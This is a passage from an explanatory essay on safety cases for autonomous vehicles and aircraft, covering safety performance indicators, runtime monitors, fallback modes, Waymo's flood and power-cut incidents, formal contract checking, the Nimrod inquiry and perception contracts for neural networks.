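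Contracts and ODDs also differ in what happens when their conditions no longer hold. A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, but a car can leave its ODD without warning, for example by driving onto ice or into fog, and its passengers still need protection. Under J3016, a driverless vehicle should therefore bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state, when it cannot safely continue the trip. The manufacturer has to specify what the vehicle will do outside its ODD as well as inside.

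### Measurements tied to claims

UL 4600 requires developers to define *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) gives the usual definition, in which an SPI consists of a measured value, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that becomes false if the value is on the wrong side of the threshold. The first United Nations rules for fully autonomous vehicles, due to take effect in January 2027, also require continuous monitoring, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026).

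If any of the three is missing, the measurement is not an SPI. How smoothly a car takes corners matters for comfort, but it may be unrelated to any safety claim. A camera's 1% miss rate does affect safety, but it needs a threshold, which depends on how well the other sensors make up for the camera's misses.

Crash rates can be SPIs, but Koopman and Kane also include measurements that give earlier warning, such as the number of pedestrians that a single sensor fails to detect. Such measurements can reveal problems that crash rates miss. In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three of the cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so a crash rate would not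 have included these events, but an SPI for the claim "the cars stay out of closed construction zones" would have counted three violations.

For the deceleration bound in the braking example, an SPI could be:

- **Claim:** Within the ODD, the car loses speed at 6 m/s² or more from full braking until it stops, in all but at most 1 in 10,000 full-braking events.
- **Measured value:** the share of full-braking events in which the fleet's cars lost speed more slowly than that.
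- **Threshold:** fewer than 1 in 10,000.

The claim is weaker than the theorem's assumption, which allows no exceptions, so the remaining 1 in 10,000 must be added to the sum of doubts about the conclusion.

A fleet with no violations in its first 50 events already meets the threshold, so the safety case should also specify how many events are needed to support the claim. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the probability of seeing no violation in *n* events is 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at *n* = 29,956, so supporting the claim with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 events without a violation. With one violation the fleet needs about 47,000 events, and with two about 63,000. A thousand cars that each brake fully once a week would take about seven months to reach 30,000.

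Those events must also resemble the ones the claim covers. If a tenth of the 30,000 were on wet roads, the fleet has only 3,000 wet stops without a violation, which supports a rate of about 1 in 1,000 for wet roads. Developers concerned about rain need a separate count for wet roads. They also need to check the instrument. An accelerometer on a 5% downhill slope reads about 0.5 m/s² too high, because it registers the braking force but not the pull of gravity along the road. If a car slows at 5.8 m/s² there, the accelerometer would record 6.3.

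### What has to follow a breach

A single weak stop does not show that the rate is above 1 in 10,000. At exactly that rate, a fleet has an 18% chance of at least one violation in its first 2,000 events. The chance of three or more is only about 0.1%, so three would be strong evidence against the claim. This is why Koopman and Kane distinguish an SPI from a safety monitor that shuts a vehicle down. Sometimes only the whole fleet's records can show that a claim is false, and there may be nothing any one car can do about it.

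Once the evidence is strong enough, the developers have to do several things:

1. Withdraw the claim, along with every claim above it that has no other support. For the braking car this includes the main claim that it stops 2 m short.
2. Restrict the cars at once to conditions in which the remaining claims are true, for instance dry roads or lower speeds.
3. Find out whether the fault lies in the measurement, the car or the assumption about roads.
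4. Repair the specification, the assumption or the requirement, argue the claim again, and restart the count if the repair makes the old events irrelevant.

Waymo went through much of this sequence in spring 2026, though in response to a single event and not to a published SPI. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes what happened. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

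Operators can also restrict service before an event. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during flooding on 18 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that Waymo stopped its San Francisco cars five days later, before a storm arrived. A forecast gives little information about any particular street, but operators get it early enough to act on it.

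If a company's fixes don't work, a regulator can narrow the company's ODD. The DMV imposed its freeway ban because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after earlier corrections and restrictions. The ban will stay in place until Waymo has corrected the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

### Monitors and what they can see

An SPI shows after many trips that an assumption was wrong. A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks a condition during operation, so it can in principle warn a car in time. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, combine such a monitor with a contract. Before deployment, engineers verify that the component meets its guarantee whenever the assumption holds. In service, the monitor checks the assumption. Together they are meant to provide

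(*A* → *G*) ∧ (¬*A* → alarm)

so that either the guarantee holds or somebody learns that it may not.

The difficulty is that a monitor often can't observe *A* itself. Sokolsky and colleagues show this with a small program that calculates the length of a journey from satellite positions. The contract assumes that each line of input contains a time, a latitude and a longitude, that these lie in the usual ranges, and that the times never decrease. But the monitor sits inside the program, and sees the input only after a standard library has read it and thrown some of it away. They wrote the program in two ways, one reading a number at a time and ignoring line breaks, the other reading a line at a time and keeping its first three numbers. Both are correct for valid input. They then considered two changes to the input:

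| Change to the input | Program that reads number by number | Program that reads line by line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new sensor adds the altitude to each line | Wrong result, and very probably an alarm, because it takes altitudes for times and times for latitudes | Correct result, because it ignores the altitude |
| The line breaks disappear | Correct result | Wrong result and no alarm, because it reads only the first position |

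Both changes violate the contract's assumption, but each harms only one of the programs, and the monitor misses one of the two harmful cases. Sokolsky and colleagues can prove before deployment that the monitor never raises an alarm on valid input, but not that it catches every invalid input. If the input ended with the number of positions it should contain, the monitor could catch the missing line breaks by detecting that most of the positions were gone.

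A monitor for the deceleration bound has a similar gap. The only direct way to check whether the road allows 6 m/s² is to brake that hard, and by then a warning is too late. Gentle braking earlier in the trip reveals little about whether the road allows harder braking. The monitor therefore has to rely on signs such as rain on the windscreen, the temperature or the look of the road. Rain will often trigger a false alarm, as it would have on Ahrens and colleagues' test road, and the monitor may miss oil or leaves on a sunny day.

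Engineers can build a monitor for a whole ODD by checking its conditions one at a time. Position, time of day and speed are easy to check, provided the map is current. Flooding, fog and roadworks are much harder, because detecting them requires cameras and software, often the same ones used to drive the car. If that software classifies a closed lane as open, the car will enter the lane and the monitor will report no violation. Road authorities' lists of closures, weather services and other cars in the fleet can provide more independent information.

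The monitor therefore has its own contract. It might guarantee an alarm within a second of reaching a slippery road, assuming that slippery roads look wet and that its camera is clean. The safety case must support these assumptions too, but the extra work can be worthwhile. If the road allows braking of less than 6 m/s² in 2% of emergency stops, and the monitor gives a timely alarm in 95% of *those*, only 0.1% of emergency stops happen on a slippery road without a timely alarm. Measuring the monitor's accuracy across all roads would not support the 95% figure, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would be correct in 98% of stops.

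### Fallback modes as second contracts

An alarm only helps if the car then does something safe. In the flood that led to the recall, detection worked and the response was inadequate. A *fallback mode* is a way of operating that a system switches to when it can no longer rely on its normal assumptions, and it should have a contract of its own. The braking car's two weak contracts, for 6 and 4 m/s², can serve as its normal and fallback modes:

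| | Assumes | Guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal mode | The road allows 6 m/s² | From 15 m/s, the car stops at least 2 m short |
| Fallback mode | The road allows 4 m/s², and the car is going no faster than 12.4 m/s | The car stops at least 2 m short |

The fallback contract allows for a more slippery road but assumes a speed of at most 12.4 m/s, which the car needs time to reach. If the monitor takes a second to react, the car travels 15 m before it starts to slow down. Slowing from 15 to 12.4 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes another 18 m. For those 33 m, the road is too slippery for the first contract and the car is too fast for the second, so neither guarantee applies. For the car to reach 12.4 m/s before it has to brake for an obstacle, the obstacle must be at least about 58 m away when the road becomes slippery.

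Developers can easily miss this gap if they argue for each mode separately in the safety case. They could shorten it with a monitor that looks further ahead, or avoid it by having the vehicle drive at 12.4 m/s whenever rain is forecast.

On ice that allows less than 4 m/s², neither contract applies, even at the lower speed. Developers can add more modes with even weaker assumptions, and the last is usually to stop and wait for help. Stopping still assumes that the car can stand safely where it stops and that somebody will come to help.

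### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off the electricity in nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. Its cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and it waits for the answer. The company's later filing to the Public Utilities Commission gives the course of the day:

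- **12:00:** The first signals fail. For several hours the cars have no notable trouble with them.
- **About 15:00:** Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power.
- **About 17:00:** Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number, answers take longer, and some cars stand still at dark junctions.
- **About 17:55:** Waymo suspends the service and has the cars park or return.

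Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the Commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. The SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops rather than cars.

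Besides the traffic jams, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, by SFCTA's account. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waiting for confirmation is a sensible fallback if remote staff answer quickly, but that assumption failed. Quick answers require that not too many cars send requests at once, and the fleet could violate this condition even if every car behaved as designed. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". UL 4600's broad definition of the item is useful here, because a safety case limited to the car would have left out the remote staff.

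The power cut also undermined the fallback by disrupting mobile-phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. Remote help depends on these networks. An argument that treated dark traffic lights and lost connections as independent events would have badly underestimated the chance of both occurring together, much as the Ariane engineers underestimated the chance that two identical guidance units would both fail.

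This case resembles Ariane in another way. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The procedure stayed the same while the fleet grew, until more cars might need help at once than the staff could handle.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This monitors the assumption that failed, and it would be an SPI if the safety case had a matching claim about how quickly staff answer. On 20 December it could have saved at most part of the 55 minutes between the rise in requests and the suspension. Waymo can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Staff then get fewer requests, but the cars more often proceed without confirmation at junctions where the company used to want a person to check. The 7,000 crossings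 are only partial evidence that this is safe, since they presumably include some that a person had confirmed.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how many remote operators the company has per car. Without that ratio, outsiders cannot estimate how large a power cut the new arrangement would withstand.

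## Does writing assumptions down help people find the weak points of a safety case?

There is fairly good evidence that contracts reveal mismatches between components, but little evidence that they direct reviewers to doubtful claims about the environment, and almost none that they reduce accidents. For example, a written limit on how many Waymo cars can ask for help at once would give a reviewer a number to compare with the fleet's size, but the reviewer might not make the comparison, and just as many cars might still get stuck.

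### Errors in a flight control system

In *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015) used the contract checker AGREE on a control system that NASA had designed for a simulated transport aircraft. Four identical computers each send a command to the devices that move a control surface. If one computer fails, its command goes to zero and the other three multiply theirs by 4/3, which keeps the average the same. The team turned English requirements into 32 guarantees for five kinds of component. On a laptop, AGREE proved the whole system's contract in 7 seconds and a single computer's contract in 115 seconds.

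The team gives three examples of the errors it found:

- A table said how to combine redundant sensor readings when their spread was below a tolerance and when it was above, but not when it was exactly equal. The team noticed this while formalising the table.
- A requirement said that if two sensors disagree, the computer should use the value from a third source. AGREE found a case in which the design instead averaged the third value with one of the sensors. The domain experts decided that the design was right and the requirement wrong.
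- One requirement set a failed command to zero, and another set its multiplier to 1 if the computer's data link failed. If both failures happen together, no component can satisfy the two formal guarantees.

The last error is the best evidence for the method, because both the engineers who wrote the requirements and those who formalised them had missed it. AGREE found it by checking whether any component could meet the contract. But Backes and colleagues don't give a total number of errors or compare AGREE with an ordinary review of the same requirements, so the study doesn't show how many of the errors a careful reader would have caught.

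All three errors also lay within a single component. Only the gap in the table would have appeared as a mismatch between components as well, because the control program makes assumptions about the readings it receives. But Backes and colleagues report that wrong connections between components often made proofs fail. Their report and the mismatch found with Pacti between a supervisor and a vehicle support the claim about mismatches reasonably well. Contracts also make the search faster. In Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), analyzing a drug-infusion pump as one large model took over an hour and proved 12 of 19 properties, while the analysis by contracts took four and a half minutes.

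Some of the benefit of writing assumptions down comes before any proof. Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015), who worked on the same aircraft model in *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, also had to clarify its requirements with domain experts.

None of the three errors was a doubtful claim about the environment. AGREE's analysis assumed that all components run on the same clock, and the team accepted this assumption after talking to the designers. Their account may have been good evidence, but AGREE could not check it.

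### Two reviewers and 45 fallacies

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three published safety cases. Two concerned European air traffic: a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft, and a proposal to treat the whole airspace as one system. The third concerned a store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. Two of the researchers independently read all three cases and marked reasoning that seemed faulty, then agreed on which marks identified real fallacies.

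| Safety case | Material reviewed | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical distance | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two reviewers' findings overlapped on only 8 of the 45 fallacies. One faulty inference occurred 15 times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. This repetition doesn't explain the small overlap, because counting the inference once still leaves 31 fallacies, of which both reviewers found only 5.

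We can roughly estimate how many fallacies both A and B missed. B found 5 of the 24 fallacies that A found. If B's 12 were the same share of all the fallacies in the documents, there would be about 58 in total, and the pair would have missed nearly half. The numbers are small, and B may have been more or less likely to notice the fallacies that A missed. Still, relying on a single reviewer for a safety case looks unwise.

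The most common fallacy was to support a claim with evidence about something else. In the case for reduced vertical distance, three of the four premises for the claim that the flight-crew training design was valid were only statements that somebody had specified parts of the training. In the whole-airspace case, the argument was that the airspace was safe because each region was safe, which left out what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to another. Contracts might have exposed this gap, because each region's contract would have needed an assumption about the aircraft entering it.

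The waste-store case states an assumption that future people who disturb the site will have present-day technology or moderate improvements on it. Greenwell and colleagues could question this assumption because it was written down, although they found it hard to imagine how to avoid making it. Written environment assumptions are supposed to help reviewers in this way, but the study had no group who read the same case without them, so it can't show what writing them down contributed.

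It also can't show whether diagrams help. The waste-store case was written as bulleted text and had by far the fewest fallacies, but it also had different authors and a different subject, and the two airspace cases were preliminary. Fallacies may also be easier to spot in a diagram.

Two NASA-sponsored reports by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill address the usefulness of safety cases more broadly. The first (2015) presents twelve example uses from a range of fields and reviews methods of evaluation. The second is *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). Examples can show what people do with safety cases, but measuring how much a list of assumptions helps takes a controlled experiment. Researchers could plant false assumptions in a safety case, give only half the reviewers a version that lists its assumptions, and count how many of the false ones each group finds.

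Language models could take part in the same experiment as reviewers looking for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) could serve as a checklist for both people and models. The share of planted errors a model finds and the share of its objections that experts uphold would be better measures of success than the number of defeaters it produces, because a fluent model can generate a plausible objection to almost any sentence. Models can also miss serious errors, as they did when they accepted Mei and Douglas's contradictory theorem as a faithful translation. False objections take up experts' time, since dismissing 300 of them at ten minutes each takes 50 hours.

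### The hazard that was on the list

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The British government commissioned *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, to look into the wider causes.

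The Nimrod had a safety case. It took nearly four years and over £400,000 to produce, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It even listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, as number H73. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what happened to that entry:

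- The aerospace company BAE Systems did not assess H73 properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40% of all hazards open and 30% unclassified.
- At the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.
- The independent adviser, a company called QinetiQ, signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
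- The Ministry of Defence's own team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

Writing the hazard down did not help, because the people responsible for checking it either didn't read the entry or didn't take it seriously. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Similar reasoning was behind the reuse of Ariane 4 software in a different rocket. The Nimrod was still the same aircraft, but its 30 years of flying were weaker evidence than they seemed because its condition and use had changed. Engineers had added another hot-air duct in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, the fleet was ageing, and it flew more demanding operations from the late 1990s.

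In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that none of the operators at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Similar complaints had come up at an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate.

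Haddon-Cave also warned that a GSN diagram can become self-fulfilling. Because its top goal is that the system is safe, authors may look for reasons to conclude that it is. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this bias among the published criticisms of safety cases, and Rushby considers countering it a central problem in evaluating them. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when properly used, and recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", writing them in-house, and giving crews and maintainers a major role.

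### Graydon's challenge to formal arguments

Either a program or a clerk with the hazard list could have refused to accept the Nimrod safety case while hazard H73 was open. Advocates of formalising safety arguments therefore have to show that doing so finds problems that simpler methods miss. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed twenty papers from 1992 to 2014 that proposed formalising all or part of a safety or security argument, or something similar. Few explicitly claimed benefits, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. The survey excluded papers about proofs used as evidence, so its findings don't count against contract proofs like those of Backes and colleagues.

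Graydon's main objection is that a computer can check the form of an argument but not what its words mean. One example has these premises:

1. Desert Bank is a bank.
2. Banks are next to rivers.

Only one of the twenty papers tried to show that real safety arguments contain errors a machine could find, and it cited the fallacies from Greenwell and colleagues' study. Graydon examined the seven kinds of fallacy in that study and argued that none was strictly an error of form. For instance, a proof checker would accept the argument that a whole airspace is safe because its regions are, if its author entered "safe regions make a safe airspace" as a rule. Machines can also miss ambiguity. The logic-programming language Prolog concludes that Desert Bank is next to a river because it doesn't distinguish a bank that holds money from the bank of a river, as a person would at once.

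Formalisation could also do harm if managers, mechanical engineers or safety assessors can't read the result. Graydon proposed testing this by measuring reading speed and comprehension. Other proposed experiments would measure how many errors of form human reviewers miss, how much time automatic checking saves them, and whether assessors agree more often about the strength of the evidence.

Rushby, who builds such tools, had already conceded that the benefit was a hypothesis and called for experiments. The reasoning is that software can check the logic, leaving scarce experts more time to examine the premises. A reviewer could also delete an assumption and see which conclusions no longer follow, as with the assumption lists Kanig and colleagues proposed.

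Rushby also argues that existing notations leave it unclear how to read an assumption, a point that doesn't depend on how common errors of form are. The claim *x*/*y* > 3 makes sense only if *y* is not zero, so the reader has to suppose that another subclaim has established this. If every subclaim may presuppose all the others, two of them can support each other. Rushby solves this by letting each subclaim rely only on those listed before it. AGREE handles circular connections between components similarly. It puts the components in order and lets each one use guarantees for the current time step only from components earlier in that order.

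More recent tool builders emphasise scale. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, call manual checking difficult, expensive and error-prone. Their method covers families of similar products, in which ten optional features can produce up to 1,024 versions. Engineers write one safety case for the whole family, and after a design change the software identifies which parts may be out of date. Scale is probably a better reason to formalise an argument than catching fallacies, because nobody will review a thousand safety cases by hand after every change. Murphy and colleagues illustrate the method on a family of medical devices, which shows that engineers can apply it, but not whether it helps reviewers find more weak claims.

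### Where reviewers spend their time

A small example by Murphy and colleagues shows how a proof can draw attention away from weaker claims. The main goal is that a system always reaches a safe state after an alarm. Three subgoals support it:

- The formula given to the checking program expresses the main goal correctly. (Evidence: expert opinion.)
- The program found no violation of the formula. (Evidence: the program's result.)
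- A successful check is enough to conclude that there are no violations. (Evidence: expert opinion.)

A reviewer with an hour to spare can rerun the program and get a definite answer, whereas questioning an expert's opinion is slower and may settle nothing. Reviewers are therefore tempted to check the subgoal that the program supports, even though it needs checking least.

The flight-control study contains a mistake that such a reviewer would miss. The English description of one property is that the number of computers with a failed output component decreases over time. The formula requires the number of *valid* commands never to increase, so it describes failures that accumulate. The formula is probably what the team meant, since a failed output is supposed to stay failed. AGREE proved the formula, and running it again would not reveal that the English description means the opposite.

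There is a bigger gap between that formula and the original requirements, which demanded a certain score on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which pilots rate how easy an aircraft is to handle. Backes and colleagues couldn't formalise a subjective rating, so they proved two properties that they considered necessary for it, including that the average command stays within limits. An aircraft could have both properties and still be hard to fly. A reviewer should spend most of the available time on this gap, preferably with a pilot, rather than on the 7-second proof.

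Long lists can also hide the entries that matter most. Haddon-Cave complained that minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones in military safety cases. Because 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were open, H73's open status didn't make it stand out. Tools that print every assumption of a proof could easily have the same effect. If a reviewer has time to examine only 20 of 200 equally prominent assumptions and picks them at random, there is a 10% chance of examining the one that matters.

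Ranking the entries by probability helps, but the order should also reflect the consequences if an assumption is false. A 5% doubt about passenger comfort matters less than a 0.1% doubt about an explosion. The full list should stay available, because somebody may have misjudged an entry that looks minor. A ranking also depends on the judgment of the people who make it, as the "Tolerable" rating for H73 shows. Maintenance crews who had dealt with the Nimrod's fuel leaks might have rated it differently.

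### Do accidents become rarer?

None of these studies measured accidents. Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. That is an informed judgement about one accident, and it supports careful hazard analysis more than it supports contracts or any particular notation.

The method with the best accident record in this field doesn't require an explicit safety argument. Developers of airliner software usually follow guidelines called DO-178C, which set 71 objectives for the most critical programs but give no explicit rationale for them. Rushby found that software-related incidents came from faulty requirements, not faulty code, which counts in the guidelines' favour. The record doesn't show that explicit arguments are useless, because the people who wrote the guidelines presumably reasoned about the same questions, and aviation has many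 other safeguards. Rushby favours explicit arguments because a good record with familiar aircraft and methods may not carry over to new ones.

Testing directly whether contracts reduce accidents would be hard. Suppose researchers followed two equally large groups of similar systems, and contracts halved the accident rate in one of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 68 accidents, roughly 45 in the group without contracts and 23 in the group with them. Aircraft and nuclear plants have too few accidents for such a study, so counting the planted errors that reviewers find is more practical, although it doesn't directly measure the effect on accidents.

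## What can a contract say about a neural network?

NASA's flight control system had written requirements, although they contained errors. For a neural network that processes camera images, often nobody can write the requirement in a form that a proof could use. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts to fit examples. Suppose the braking car uses a camera and such a network, and the supplier promises that the network detects pedestrians. A formal guarantee would have to define which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to do that. Developers instead have a collection of labelled images, and the labels give the right answer only for those images.

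Researchers can prove some properties defined over pixels, such as *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a particular image hardly change the network's output. But a network can be locally robust and still miss a pedestrian in the image and in every slightly changed version of it.

It is hard to write a contract for a neural network when its input is an image. A network that receives a distance and a speed and chooses a braking force can have an ordinary contract, because all three are quantities in the system model. For networks that take camera images, researchers have tried bounding the error in the output, using the controller to derive a condition that the output must meet, and replacing the network with a table of measured errors.

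### Bounding the error

The sensor contract in the braking example, like ScenicProver's perception contract, avoids referring to pixels by limiting the error in the measured distance. But a single limit can be stricter than necessary. For example, a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error in its estimated position than a car at the edge.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, therefore let the permitted error depend on the situation. Their *perception contract* is a formula that relates the true values, such as position and heading, to the network's estimates of them. The safety proof has four steps:

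1. Engineers prove that the controller is safe with perfect perception, using an inductive invariant.
2. They call an estimate acceptable in a given state if the controller preserves the invariant when it acts on that estimate.
3. They find a formula that permits only acceptable estimates in every state that satisfies the invariant. This is the perception contract.
4. If the camera and network meet the contract in every state the system reaches, the invariant holds after every step, so the system is safe.

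The invariant must allow for small errors in the network's output. One invariant for a lane-keeping car required the car to get closer to the centre line at every step. Very near the line, even an accurate network may estimate that the car is on the wrong side, and the controller then steers away from the line. Astorga and colleagues therefore applied the requirement only when the car is far enough from the line.

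Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write these formulas by hand, so a program learns them from images with known true values. The program runs the network on each image and records the true and estimated values as a pair. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that permits all these pairs. A verifier then looks for a permitted pair that breaks the invariant, and the algorithm revises the formula until the verifier finds none. One branch of a learned contract requires the true and estimated heading angles to add up to less than 0.132, a condition an engineer would be unlikely to guess. They tested the method on a lane-following electric vehicle and a farm robot that drives between crop rows. The contracts generalised well to new images from the machines' own runs.

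The verifier can't establish that the network meets the contract. A formula that permitted only the recorded pairs would pass every check, but the network might violate it on the next image. The safety case therefore needs an environment claim that the camera's future images resemble those in the collection closely enough for the network to stay within the contract. Engineers can support this claim with tests where they can measure the true position.

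Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, put a number on part of this claim. For each true state, their contract permits all estimates within a certain radius of a central value. A larger radius makes it easier for the network to meet the contract and harder to prove the system safe. If a share *p̂* of *n* randomly chosen images meets the contract, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share *p* satisfies

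*p* ≥ *p̂* − √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Engineers need about 34,500 images to keep the gap between *p̂* and the guaranteed share to one percentage point at 99.9% confidence. The formula holds if they chose the contract before drawing the images, but the published algorithm fits the contract to the same images, so a safety case should repeat the count on new images. Also, *p* is a share of images, not of landings, so engineers can't add 1 − *p* directly to the doubts about a landing.

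If the proof fails for the full range of conditions, their algorithm narrows the range until the proof succeeds or it finds a counterexample. For a prototype aircraft landing system, it identified low sun as a possible danger. This amounts to calculating part of an operational design domain. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes that calculation the explicit aim of a more general kind of perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) applies such contracts in reverse during operation, to infer which true states could have produced the network's output.

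### Working back from the controller

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives a condition on a network's output without examining the network. Like the quotient of two contracts, this condition specifies what a missing part must do. The paper's example is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35° away from it.

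The simplest version divides both position and heading into three ranges, which gives nine possible states and nine possible estimates. The analysis first checks that the system is safe when every estimate is correct, and then allows the network to output any estimate. An algorithm works backwards from the failures and removes every estimate that could lead to one. The remaining sequences of estimates form the *weakest assumption*. A network keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

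Many wrong estimates turn out to be harmless. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the line and points more than 11.66° to the right. Three of the nine estimates are then safe:

- right of the line, pointing right (the correct estimate)
- right of the line, pointing roughly straight ahead
- near the line, pointing right

The controller responds to all three by turning left. Developers can test a network against such rules, which are easier to satisfy than a requirement that its estimates be correct. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner was using the rules to help work out requirements for the network.

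The weakest assumption can also serve as a runtime monitor. On a real taxiway the aircraft doesn't know its true position, so the monitor uses a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. This monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 303 possible estimates, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709.

Those seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the simplest model. The estimate determines the controller's command, and the command determines the next position. The monitor can therefore follow the modelled aircraft from its starting point without independent measurement, and abort when an estimate would lead to a dangerous command. The safety case must still include an argument that the real aircraft starts where the model does and moves as the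 model predicts. If a gust pushes the aircraft sideways, the monitor will track the wrong position and may not raise an alarm.

The monitor's safety guarantee holds even if future images don't resemble earlier ones, but any estimate of how often the monitor will abort depends on that resemblance. In the model, the probability of an abort approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. If engineers test the network against the assumption but don't install the monitor, the safety claim also depends on future images resembling earlier ones.

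### A table of measured errors

A few months earlier, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, had asked how likely the same aircraft is to fail. They replaced the camera and network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true state. The probabilities came from running TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. These are the results for heading:

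| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Combining the table with models of the controller and aircraft gives a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far within a given number of steps. One calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, and the size of the network doesn't affect the calculation time.

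TaxiNet estimated the correct heading range for 70% of the images and the correct position range, out of five, for 62%. Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a guard, a set of rules that use the network's internal values to reject images on which it is likely to make a large error. The guard rejected 18% of the images, and accuracy on the rest was 76% for heading and 66% for position. Adding the guard lowered the calculated probability of failure.

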